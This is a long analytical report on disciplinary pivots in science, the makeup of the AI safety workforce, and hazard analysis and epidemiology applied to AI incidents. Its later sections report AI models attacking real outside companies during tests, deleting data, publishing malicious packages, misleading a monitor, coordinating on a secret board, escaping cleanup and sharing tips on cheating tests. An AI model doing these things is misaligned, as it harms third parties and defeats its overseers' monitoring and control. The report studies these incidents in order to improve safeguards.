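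The larger the pivot, the less likely a paper was to be among the most cited 5% in its field and year. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots reached that level, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) write in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* that Hill's evidence supports explaining the penalty by the ties of researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts to their old field.

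Hill and colleagues used COVID-19 to test whether urgency removes the penalty. Papers on the disease did well overall, but those whose authors had moved furthest did worse than the rest. This is the most relevant result for a new safety-critical field, because nobody had specialised in COVID-19 before the pandemic and researchers from nearby subjects still had an advantage.

The penalty may be partly temporary. As a physicist writes more papers on biology, each new one is closer to their previous work and counts as a smaller pivot. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' early papers with their late ones and found that those who had changed direction most also had the largest gains in citations. But a scientist who goes from two citations per paper to six has gained 200% and can still have far fewer than a colleague who kept the same direction and went from 10 to 12. People whose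 early work attracted little attention also have more reason to leave it and more room to improve. The comparison omits anyone who changed direction and then stopped publishing.

### Outsiders who solve problems

Other studies find that outsiders produce more than their share of important work. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) covers about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. It measures how far researchers had moved from their previous work by comparing the journals they had published in before with the journal that published the new paper. Biomedical papers whose authors had moved furthest were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10% of their year. The relationship was stronger in physics but did not hold for patents.

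Shi and Evans also scored how unusual each author's career was, and how unusual the combination of backgrounds was within each team. Neither score predicted highly cited papers as well as the distance between the authors and their audience did. A team with similar backgrounds could still write highly cited papers if it took its work to a distant field. This counts against treating a mixed team as the goal, although Shi and Evans do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their data also cover only published papers, so outsiders whose work journals rejected are missing.

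Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, also had data on unsuccessful attempts. They studied InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' research problems online and offers prizes for solutions. The 166 problems came from the laboratories of 26 firms, whose own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of work. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem by applying principles of electromagnetism.

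Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The evidence is fairly thin, because only 39 of the 320 people in the analysis were winners, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. The problems were also ones that firms had chosen to post. If a firm's chemists solve the problems that suit chemists and post the rest, people from other fields will have an unusually good chance.

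The winners seem to have succeeded mostly by applying something they already knew to a problem that was new to them. Nearly three-quarters had based their solution at least partly on one that they or someone else had already developed. They were not amateurs. Across the whole survey, 65% of people had doctorates, and respondents who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win.

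### How an average loss can hide a better chance

A group can do worse on average and still produce more breakthroughs. Suppose insiders and outsiders each start 100 projects, with these invented results:

| Value of the project | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (failure) | 0 | 60 |
| 10 (useful) | 95 | 30 |
| 40 (breakthrough) | 5 | 10 |
| Average value | 11.5 | 7 |

An outsider's project is worth about 40% less on average but is twice as likely to be a breakthrough, with a 10% chance instead of 5%. A funder who backs ten insiders therefore has a 40% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a funder who backs ten outsiders has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Backing outsiders is the better plan if one solution is enough and failures do little harm. InnoCentive's clients were in this position because they paid only for solutions that worked. Each problem attracted about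 ten submissions on average, and fewer than 5% of all submissions won a prize. The rest went unpaid.

This cannot fully reconcile the studies, however, because Hill and colleagues found that pivots reduce the chance of a highly cited paper as well as average citation impact. A better explanation is that the studies measured different kinds of distance. Hill's measure is large when authors stop drawing on the literature they know, while Shi and Evans's is large when authors publish for an unfamiliar audience, which they can do using their old methods. For example, the psychologists who studied cockpit controls in the 1940s worked on problems far from those of most psychologists, but still used psychological methods.

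Suppose 7% of insiders' papers become highly cited, and 100 outsiders enter the field and write one paper each. Twenty of them bring a method the field lacked, and four of their papers become highly cited. The other 80 start from scratch, and only one of their papers becomes highly cited. The outsiders' overall rate is 5%, below the insiders' 7%, but the rate for the 20 who brought a method is 20%. In alignment research, a psychologist can use most of their training to run experiments on AI models, but little of it if they retrain to design neural networks.

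Nobody has yet tested this explanation by applying both measures to the same papers. Part of the disagreement could also come from how the studies define success. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with others in its field, while Shi and Evans compared each paper with all those in the database from the same year. The latter comparison may favour authors who move to a field where papers tend to get more citations.

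### Publications, pay and grants

Researchers who combine disciplines without leaving their own also face disadvantages. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) summarises research by Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko on about 850 scientists at American research centres and their roughly 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary received more citations but published less. Leahey attributes the lower output mainly to the time it takes to learn new concepts and techniques, and to the difficulty of communicating within mixed teams. Peer review was less of an obstacle than the researchers had expected, which is consistent with the small and mixed effects that Xiang and colleagues found in their earlier study of physics journals. *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*,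 also by Leahey, describes interviews with 18 scholars whom a foundation had paid to train in a second field. They made a similar complaint about time, though they also mentioned problems with how others evaluated their work.

Differences in ability could distort such comparisons between people. *The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by comparing articles by the same person, using 23,926 articles by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida from 2008 to 2013. Articles that drew on their disciplines more evenly than the same researcher's other articles received fewer citations, but from a wider range of disciplines. Fontana and colleagues see this as a conflict between the researcher's interest in building a reputation and the public's interest in spreading knowledge. The number and range of citations were both lower for articles that connected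 more distant disciplines and both higher for articles that cited more disciplines, so neither case involved this conflict.

Fontana and colleagues also had data on pay and grants for some of these researchers. Those who drew on more disciplines earned lower wages but won more grants, after adjusting for how long they had been in academia. This analysis compares different people, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of articles.

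The finding about grants seems to conflict with Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*. They examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's main scheme for basic research over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. From this, Bromham and colleagues gave each proposal a score d, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even split between very distant fields. Their fitted curve is

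chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × d))

A proposal in a single field has a 20.5% chance of being funded, compared with 14.7% for one with the highest interdisciplinarity score. A researcher who applied once a year, with the same chance each time, would wait an average of about 4.9 years for a grant with single-field proposals and 6.8 years with the most interdisciplinary ones. The pattern held in nearly all fields and did not depend on the applicants' institution. Bromham and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers are biased against interdisciplinary proposals or the proposals are weaker on average.

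*Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Sun et al., 2021) reports more encouraging results from British research grants. The study paired researchers who had won grants from more than one of the national research councils with similar researchers funded by only one. The interdisciplinary researchers' publications had less impact at first, but these researchers eventually won more grants and more money. The results are compatible with the Australian ones, because everyone in the British comparison had already won funding, so it provides little evidence about applicants who gave up after several rejections. The first grant may be the hardest to get, and a funder that wants people to change field could help most at that stage.

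### The price of a new direction

Funders can also try to redirect scientists by offering money for a particular topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health did this. Even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of money. But the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, and Myers concluded that this might outweigh the extra cost.

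Redirecting scientists is expensive partly because much of the money can go to people who would have done the work anyway. Suppose a funder awards ten grants of $1 million each for research on a new topic, and eight go to scientists who already study it. The funder has spent $10 million to move two people, or $5 million per person, although the other eight may do useful work with the money. This is less of a problem for a topic that hardly anyone studies yet, but its funders may also have fewer good applicants.

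Changing field should be easier at the start of a career, before a researcher has built a laboratory and a reputation. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words in each subject's published abstracts. The distance was 0.07 between computer hardware and theoretical computer science, and 0.64 between psychology and neuroscience. The average move was 0.305, about the distance between physics and astronomy.

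An applicant who moved this average distance was 0.8 percentage points less likely to get a place than one who stayed in the same subject. Overall, 15% of applicants succeeded. The penalty is small, equivalent to a grade average about 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. It may be smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field, but this effect was significant on only two of the study's three measures of distance.

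The effect on students who enrolled was larger. At any given time, those who had moved the average distance were 10.7% less likely to graduate. Among students still enrolled, if 20% of those who had stayed in their subject graduated in a particular year, about 18% of those who had moved that far would.

Xiang and colleagues found no sign that a few outstanding successes made up for this. Students who had moved further were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their year for publications or citations. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders take bigger risks for bigger rewards, but the publication data were incomplete. The researchers matched students to publications by name and assumed that the 28% of students with no match had published nothing. Doctoral students have also had less time than established scientists to master a method that another field might need.

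### Do movers differ from those who stay?

People choose whether to change field, so those who move may have different results because they were already different from those who stay. Applicants who moved further had slightly lower undergraduate grades, averaging about 3.53 compared with 3.61 for those who stayed. Xiang and colleagues adjusted for grades, test scores and the rank of the applicant's university, but they could not adjust for every difference. For example, someone less attached to any one discipline may be more likely both to move and to leave before graduating.

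Selection can also make changing field look less harmful than it is. If an admissions committee accepts outsiders only when they have some other strength, those who enrol will be better than typical outsiders. Xiang and colleagues think the true effect on graduation is probably worse than their estimate. The same applies to established scientists if only the most confident ones attempt a large move.

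Events that force researchers to change topic help to separate these explanations. When journals retract a paper, researchers who had built on it may have to look for another topic, whatever their temperament. Hill and colleagues found that these researchers moved further than similar scientists, and that the impact of their work fell. This suggests that changing field itself lowers the impact of a researcher's work. But researchers forced out of a topic have not chosen the new one for its fit with their skills, and may do worse than scientists whom an employer recruits for a particular method.

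## Who does alignment research now

The value of recruiting someone from a distant field depends partly on who already works in the new one. Several sources count AI safety researchers by employer, paper or topic, but there is much less evidence on which fields these researchers trained in.

### How many people work on AI safety

Most counts cover AI safety as a whole, which includes work on misuse and public policy as well as alignment. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who listed organisations and estimated the safety staff at each, mostly from their websites and published research. McAleese estimated that there were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers in September 2025, up from 300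 and 100 in 2022. There seems to be no newer count, and 80,000 Hours still used this one in 2026. At the 21% annual growth rate in McAleese's model, the technical workforce would reach about 750 by late 2026.

The true number is probably higher. McAleese counts only 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) makes a rough estimate for the same three companies and xAI, which Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, reports as about 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total to about 900. But Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", so its count may include people McAleese would leave out. McAleese's list also has at least one error that inflates the total, because it includes Apart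 Research twice, with 10 staff and with 40.

80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now have full-time jobs in the field. That would be about nine in ten people if the field had only 1,100, so either the field is considerably larger or BlueDot defines safety jobs more broadly.

Counting organisations also misses many of the people who publish. In an automated classification of 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be checked, only 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. Many of the other authors may write one safety paper and move on, but some must be working on safety full-time in ordinary university departments.

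### What they trained in

Nobody appears to have published a count of alignment researchers by degree subject. The fellowship programme MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort, has released figures on degree level but not subject. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 40% of the former fellows who responded had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants with doctorates rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then falling to 8% in summer 2026. The categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing data may explain much of the fall.

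Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people in about 2022. All had studied at least one scientific or technical subject, most often computer science or mathematics. One, who had a master's in psychology and had gone on to a PhD in neuroscience, found so few jobs combining AI safety with social science that they decided to create one, and they asked not to be considered a safety researcher. The eleven were not a random sample, and the field has grown a great deal since.

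In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that more than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. Respondents had expected less support for this among their colleagues. In written answers, they described the typical alignment researcher as someone with a scientific or technical background and strong mathematical skills. Several asked for more cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and others mentioned neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. Few suggested how to bring such people into the field.

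These answers are evidence of what some researchers felt was missing, which may differ from what would help. AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on two online forums, so it probably missed researchers who don't read them. The company also favours neglected approaches to alignment, so it has some interest in finding that the field is too narrow.

A proper count would not be very difficult. Someone could combine the staff lists of safety organisations with the author lists of recent safety papers, remove duplicates, and draw 400 names at random. Two researchers could each look up everyone's degrees in CVs and theses, recording the first degree as well as the last, since a physicist with a doctorate in machine learning has had both kinds of training. If 5% of the sample had trained in psychology, the true share would probably lie between about 3% and 7%. At half an hour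 per name, each researcher would need about 200 hours. The hardest people to classify would be company staff who publish nothing and have no public CV.

### From philosophy to experiments on models

The field's topics have changed more visibly than the people working in it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued on philosophical grounds that a highly capable AI could be catastrophic. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Once large language models arrived, researchers could study such problems by running experiments.

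A dataset of 323 events in the field's history, such as new organisations, grants and publications, gives a rough measure of the change. Foundations and strategy, the more philosophical and mathematical part of the field, accounted for 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to mid-2026. Technical safety research rose to about 60%. However, the dataset includes only the events its compiler collected, and it covers recent years in more detail.

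The percentages also exaggerate the decline. Work on foundations accounted for six of the nine events in the first period (67%) and about five of the 82 events other than grants in the last (6%), so its share fell mostly because everything else grew. Some of the decline was real. In 2024, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main centre for the mathematics of idealised agents, switched from research to communications and policy.

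This does not show that philosophers and mathematicians left the field. Some may now run experiments on language models, and the dataset would record the experiments but not the researchers' disciplines.

### Safety and ethics researchers

The neighbouring field of AI ethics studies harms such as biased decisions and who should be held responsible for them. Roytburg and Miller measured how often its researchers co-author papers with safety researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same field.

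If these authors had chosen their co-authors at random, about half the links would have been within one group, so the divide is real. But the 83.1% probably makes it look too sharp. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with their own group. For every 100 links across the divide, that implies about 277 within safety and 215 within ethics:

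(277 + 215) / (277 + 215 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

The three figures are therefore consistent if every link is one of these three kinds. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. The calculation must either leave out these people, who are the most likely to connect the two groups, or assign each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics depends on a few authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators and has little to do with the divide. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors were within five steps of each other, compared with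 21.5% after shuffling.

The study sorts people by topic, and many researchers on both sides may be computer scientists. But AI ethics draws more on applied ethics and the social study of technology. An alignment group that wants someone trained in those fields could look first among AI ethics researchers, who already know something about AI.

### Underrepresented and underweighted backgrounds

A background is underrepresented if its share of the field is smaller than its share of some comparison group, such as everyone with a science doctorate. Geologists are almost certainly underrepresented in alignment research, but they are underweighted only if one more geologist would contribute more to the field than one more machine-learning researcher.

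Suppose a field has m machine-learning researchers and p psychologists, and its output is worth

value = 10√m + 4√p

Because of the square roots, each extra person of one kind adds less than the one before. With 100 machine-learning researchers and four psychologists, another machine-learning researcher adds about 0.50 and another psychologist about 0.94. Psychology is underweighted until there are 16 psychologists, when the next one would add slightly less than another machine-learning researcher. The best share for psychology is therefore about 14%. If psychologists were a quarter as useful, with √p in place of 4√p, the fifth would add only 0.24, and psychology would not be underweighted even though it was just as rare.

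The same calculation should account for how hard it is to change fields. If half the psychologists left before contributing anything, the expected gain from recruiting one would fall from 0.94 to 0.47, just below the 0.50 from a machine-learning researcher who stayed.

Nobody knows the right mix of disciplines for alignment research, so employers have to look for signs that they should hire from another field. One promising sign is that current researchers keep doing a task badly, or not at all, when another discipline has a working method for it. The method should also be hard for them to learn from a book or a short course, which is how Greenwood and other doctors learned much of their statistics.

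The table lists some of the field's tasks with two rough measures of supply: the number of safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and the number of staff in McAleese's 2025 count. The skills listed are a judgement about what each task requires.

| Task | Skills needed | Conference papers | Staff counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a model's internal computations | Machine learning, linear algebra | 657 | 122 |
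| Training and supervising models | Machine learning, studies of human judgement | 621 | No separate category |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses, and making them robust | Machine learning, computer security | 584 | 21 |
| Monitoring and controlling models in use | Software and security engineering | 62 | 15 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Experimental design, statistics, knowledge of the hazard | 55 | 100 |
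| Preventing harm from groups of AI systems | Game theory, economics | 45 | 11 |
| Theory of idealised agents | Mathematics, philosophy | 27 | 8 |
| Investigating incidents | Accident analysis, causal inference | No category | No category |
| Managing researchers | Management experience | Not applicable | Few, according to 80,000 Hours |

The staff figures are crude because McAleese put each organisation in a single category. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's technical staff count as interpretability researchers. The conference figures leave out work that companies and government institutes publish as reports, which probably explains why testing for dangerous capabilities has many staff but few papers.

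A specialty can also be small because there is little demand for it. Few people work on the theory of idealised agents, but the researchers in AE Studio's survey rated theoretical work as less promising than interpretability and testing. They could be wrong, and many of them also thought that current research covered the possible approaches poorly, but the small number of theorists does not show that the field undervalues them. There is better evidence of a shortage of managers, because organisations are trying to hire them. 80,000 Hours reports that the field has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers, so some senior researchers manage out of necessity.

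### The case for machine-learning skill first

Many people in the field would prioritize more machine-learning skill over more disciplinary breadth. According to Nonlinear's guide, technical safety research requires a strong understanding of machine learning, and the main concepts of machine learning matter even for strategy and field-building. Most of the tasks in the table involve experiments on models. A psychologist who cannot run such experiments has to wait for someone who can, and a group with ten psychologists and one engineer would probably gain more from a second engineer than from another psychologist. When MATS scores applicants to its experimental track, machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical-skill score, and research experience in a distant area counts for only 60% of its normal value.

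The history of other safety-critical fields somewhat supports this view. Physicists built most of early health physics, and epidemiology did well for decades with doctors who had learned some statistics.

The supply of junior researchers is growing quickly. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. The number of research fellows alone is more than three times McAleese's estimate of the entire technical workforce in 2025. Not all of them will stay, and some trained in subjects other than machine learning, but each additional junior researcher is likely to add less than the one before. 80,000 Hours finds that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants. This suggests that the field is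 shorter of experienced people than of people willing to learn. An experienced manager or experimenter from another discipline might therefore add more than another recent machine-learning graduate, though perhaps not more than an experienced machine-learning researcher.

People can also acquire machine-learning skills without having a machine-learning background. One of the researchers Nonlinear interviewed had moved from biology and bioinformatics to statistics and machine learning. Another, Ramana Kumar, advised people who want to work on theory to learn mathematics and computer science first, and then suggested economics, psychology, philosophy and cybernetics. It is reasonable to expect most technical recruits to understand how models work and to run a simple experiment on one. If two candidates meet that standard, the one who knows more machine learning is not automatically the better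 choice, because alignment research already has plenty of that expertise and may lack what the other candidate knows.

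## Safety engineering and epidemiology in alignment research

Safety engineers are trained to look for ways a system could cause harm before it does, and epidemiologists to count and explain harm after it happens. In 2026, AI companies published enough about their own accidents to allow a rough test of whether alignment research gives these backgrounds too little weight.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety research already extends older safety engineering. They sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and they compare this work to reliability engineers' efforts to make equipment perform consistently. The review shows that the two fields share problems, but it is weak evidence that they share methods or people, because a machine-learning researcher can study robustness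 without ever seeing a hazard analysis. The review's search also ended in November 2023, before AI agents were widely used.

### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

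Claude Opus 4.7 failed to complete its task, found a real company with nearly the same name as its target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed, and the model eventually broke into a third party's machine.

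### A hazard analysis of the tests

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the version Nancy Leveson developed, an analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, the analyst identifies how each control action could be unsafe if omitted, taken in the wrong conditions, taken too early or late, stopped too soon, or continued too long. Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might do any of these things, for example because of a mistaken belief about the system's state.

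In the cybersecurity tests, the loss is damage to an outsider's systems. The hazard is that a model told to attack can reach a computer whose owner has not agreed to the attack. Anthropic and Irregular control the prompt, the network and the start of each run, while the model controls the attack. Transcripts and network logs provide feedback.

| Control action | How it can be unsafe | What happened | Safeguard |
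|---|---|---|---|
| Start the run | Staff start it while the internet is open | Both companies thought the network was closed | Check the network before every test |
| Set limits for the model | Nobody sets them | Prompts did not state which systems were in scope | List permitted targets and forbid the rest |
| Stop the run | Staff act too late or never | Runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and one from January came to light in August | Monitor live and block dangerous actions |
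| Let the model give up | The command does not work | The model tried to give up eight times | Test the command, and check that the task is possible |

Most of these safeguards closely match those Anthropic adopted in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

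These are ordinary questions about starting, limiting and stopping a process. A safety engineer could have asked them before the accident without knowing how a language model works, though any analysis written afterwards will look prescient. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about an AI agent inside an AI company and found that it could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss. This was an exercise on paper, so it doesn't show that STPA prevents accidents.

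A safety engineer might also have questioned Anthropic's decision to leave one set of tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5. The tasks, which Anthropic had in early versions, were impossible to complete, and the model was rewarded for accepting this. Anthropic left them out partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake. In industries such as chemicals, engineers review a change like this by asking what protection the removed part provided. Safety engineers might still have left the tasks out, since the version without them scored only slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests.

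### What the hazard analysis would have missed

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, the company had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

An analyst could have predicted that a model might mistake a real system for a simulated one, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that the obvious safeguard, clearer evidence that the system is real, would have done little. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from just before it committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then noted that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, much as it had without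 the added signs. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

Reminders also wore off quickly. When researchers told the model to stay within the task's scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Measuring this required people who could run experiments on language models. A safety engineer could have suggested the question and proposed safeguards, such as a closed network, that work regardless of the answer.

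The incidents are a fairly good sign that safety engineering gets too little weight, because Anthropic, a leading AI company, lacked checks that are routine in other hazardous work. But Anthropic introduced many of these checks within about a month, and it does not mention hiring safety engineers to do it. A company may need only a few safety engineers if it hires them before an accident happens.

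### Fault trees and safety cases

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with the accident and works back to the events that could cause it. If any one of several events is enough, the analyst joins them with "or" and can estimate the combined probability by adding their probabilities when these are small. If all of them must happen, the analyst joins them with "and" and multiplies their probabilities, provided the events are independent.

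Suppose a test harms an outsider only if the internet is reachable, the model attacks an outside target, and the monitor misses the attack. The internet is reachable if staff misconfigure the network (probability 0.009) or the model breaks out (0.001), about 0.01 in total. If the model then attacks an outsider 2% of the time and the monitor misses 10% of attacks, the risk per run is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002

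or two in 100,000. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's results show how the calculation could go wrong. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same mistaken belief could therefore lead to an attack and hide it. If half of all attacks involve this belief, and the monitor misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it misses 50% overall. The risk is then ten in 100,000, five times the first estimate.

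A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for these tests might claim that the network is closed, that the model will stay within scope even if the network is open, and that a monitor will end the run if the model strays. Before July 2026, Anthropic would have struggled to support any of these claims. Nobody had validated the network carefully enough to find the open connection. The company had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Automated reviewers generally read only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished.

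Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Outside reviewers can help. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. One of its employees and a researcher from another organisation also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system together and found several new vulnerabilities.

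### What counts as a case

Epidemiologists investigating an outbreak begin with a case definition, which specifies the signs, place and period that make someone a case. They often count suspected and confirmed cases separately. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, makes a similar distinction, where a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions.

Public lists of AI incidents use different definitions. The OECD separates incidents from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. For example, it classed OpenAI's warning about its upcoming models as a hazard in *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and grades the incidents it includes by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them.

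Definitions also determine whether two events are separate cases. OpenAI's agents once took over a wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said this was similar to incidents it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for what to disclose. Anthropic counts four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as one incident, so its total is four incidents or seven runs, depending on which is counted. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A company can still choose a definition that suits it, but if it applies that definition consistently, outsiders can compare one period with another.

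### From 19 cases to a rate

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 2026. They date from January to 6 October, about two a month. To calculate the risk per run, an epidemiologist would also need a denominator, the number of runs in which such a case could have occurred, which the report doesn't include. The risk would be 19 per million if there were a million such runs, but only about 0.2 per million if there were 100 million.

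Anthropic has published denominators, and the choice between them matters a great deal:

| Cases | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs, known in July | 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| 3 incidents, known in July | The same 141,006 runs | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| 7 runs, known in September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1.5 per 100 million |

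The last rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, mainly because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts in which the model had no instructions to attack anything. This is like dividing a hospital's infections by the country's population. The best denominator would be the number of cybersecurity runs in which the internet was actually open, but Anthropic has not published that number.

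Once a model is in that position, the risk could be high. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic cautions that this rate is probably inflated, because the program running the simulation tries to provoke misbehaviour.

Nineteen cases at OpenAI and four at Anthropic don't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous, because the companies may have differed in how many runs they carried out, how carefully they searched them and how they defined a case.

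### Surveillance

Surveillance is the continuing collection of cases. It is passive if officials wait for reports and active if they go looking. OpenAI's experience shows the danger of looking too late. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a group of its models used a secret message board throughout May and June, and staff did not notice for weeks. The models broke out again two days after staff cleaned up the affected system.

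Late discovery also distorts trends. All four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but the company learned of three of them only in August or September. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. The later decline may be real, because OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, or it could mean that nobody has found the later cases yet. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring, which could raise the count even if the models behave no worse. An epidemiologist could use past delays to estimate how many recent cases are still missing, though only roughly with 19 cases.

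Reports from the public have a different weakness, which is that people are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in 698 of more than 180,000 transcripts users had shared on X, or about 0.4%. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* reports that cases rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. They rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so publicity alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Wider use of agents might explain it. If use also rose fivefold, the risk per use stayed the same.

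OpenAI also searches for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and finds that these are roughly twice as likely to contain a problem as other conversations. This is a sensible way to find examples of problems, but it is a poor way to count them. If 5% of conversations worsened, and 2% of those contained a problem compared with 1% of the rest, the search would find only about 10% of all the problems, and 98% of the conversations it selected would not contain one.

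Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was active surveillance. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a method that missed 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Hiding invented incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of what share of incidents the search misses.

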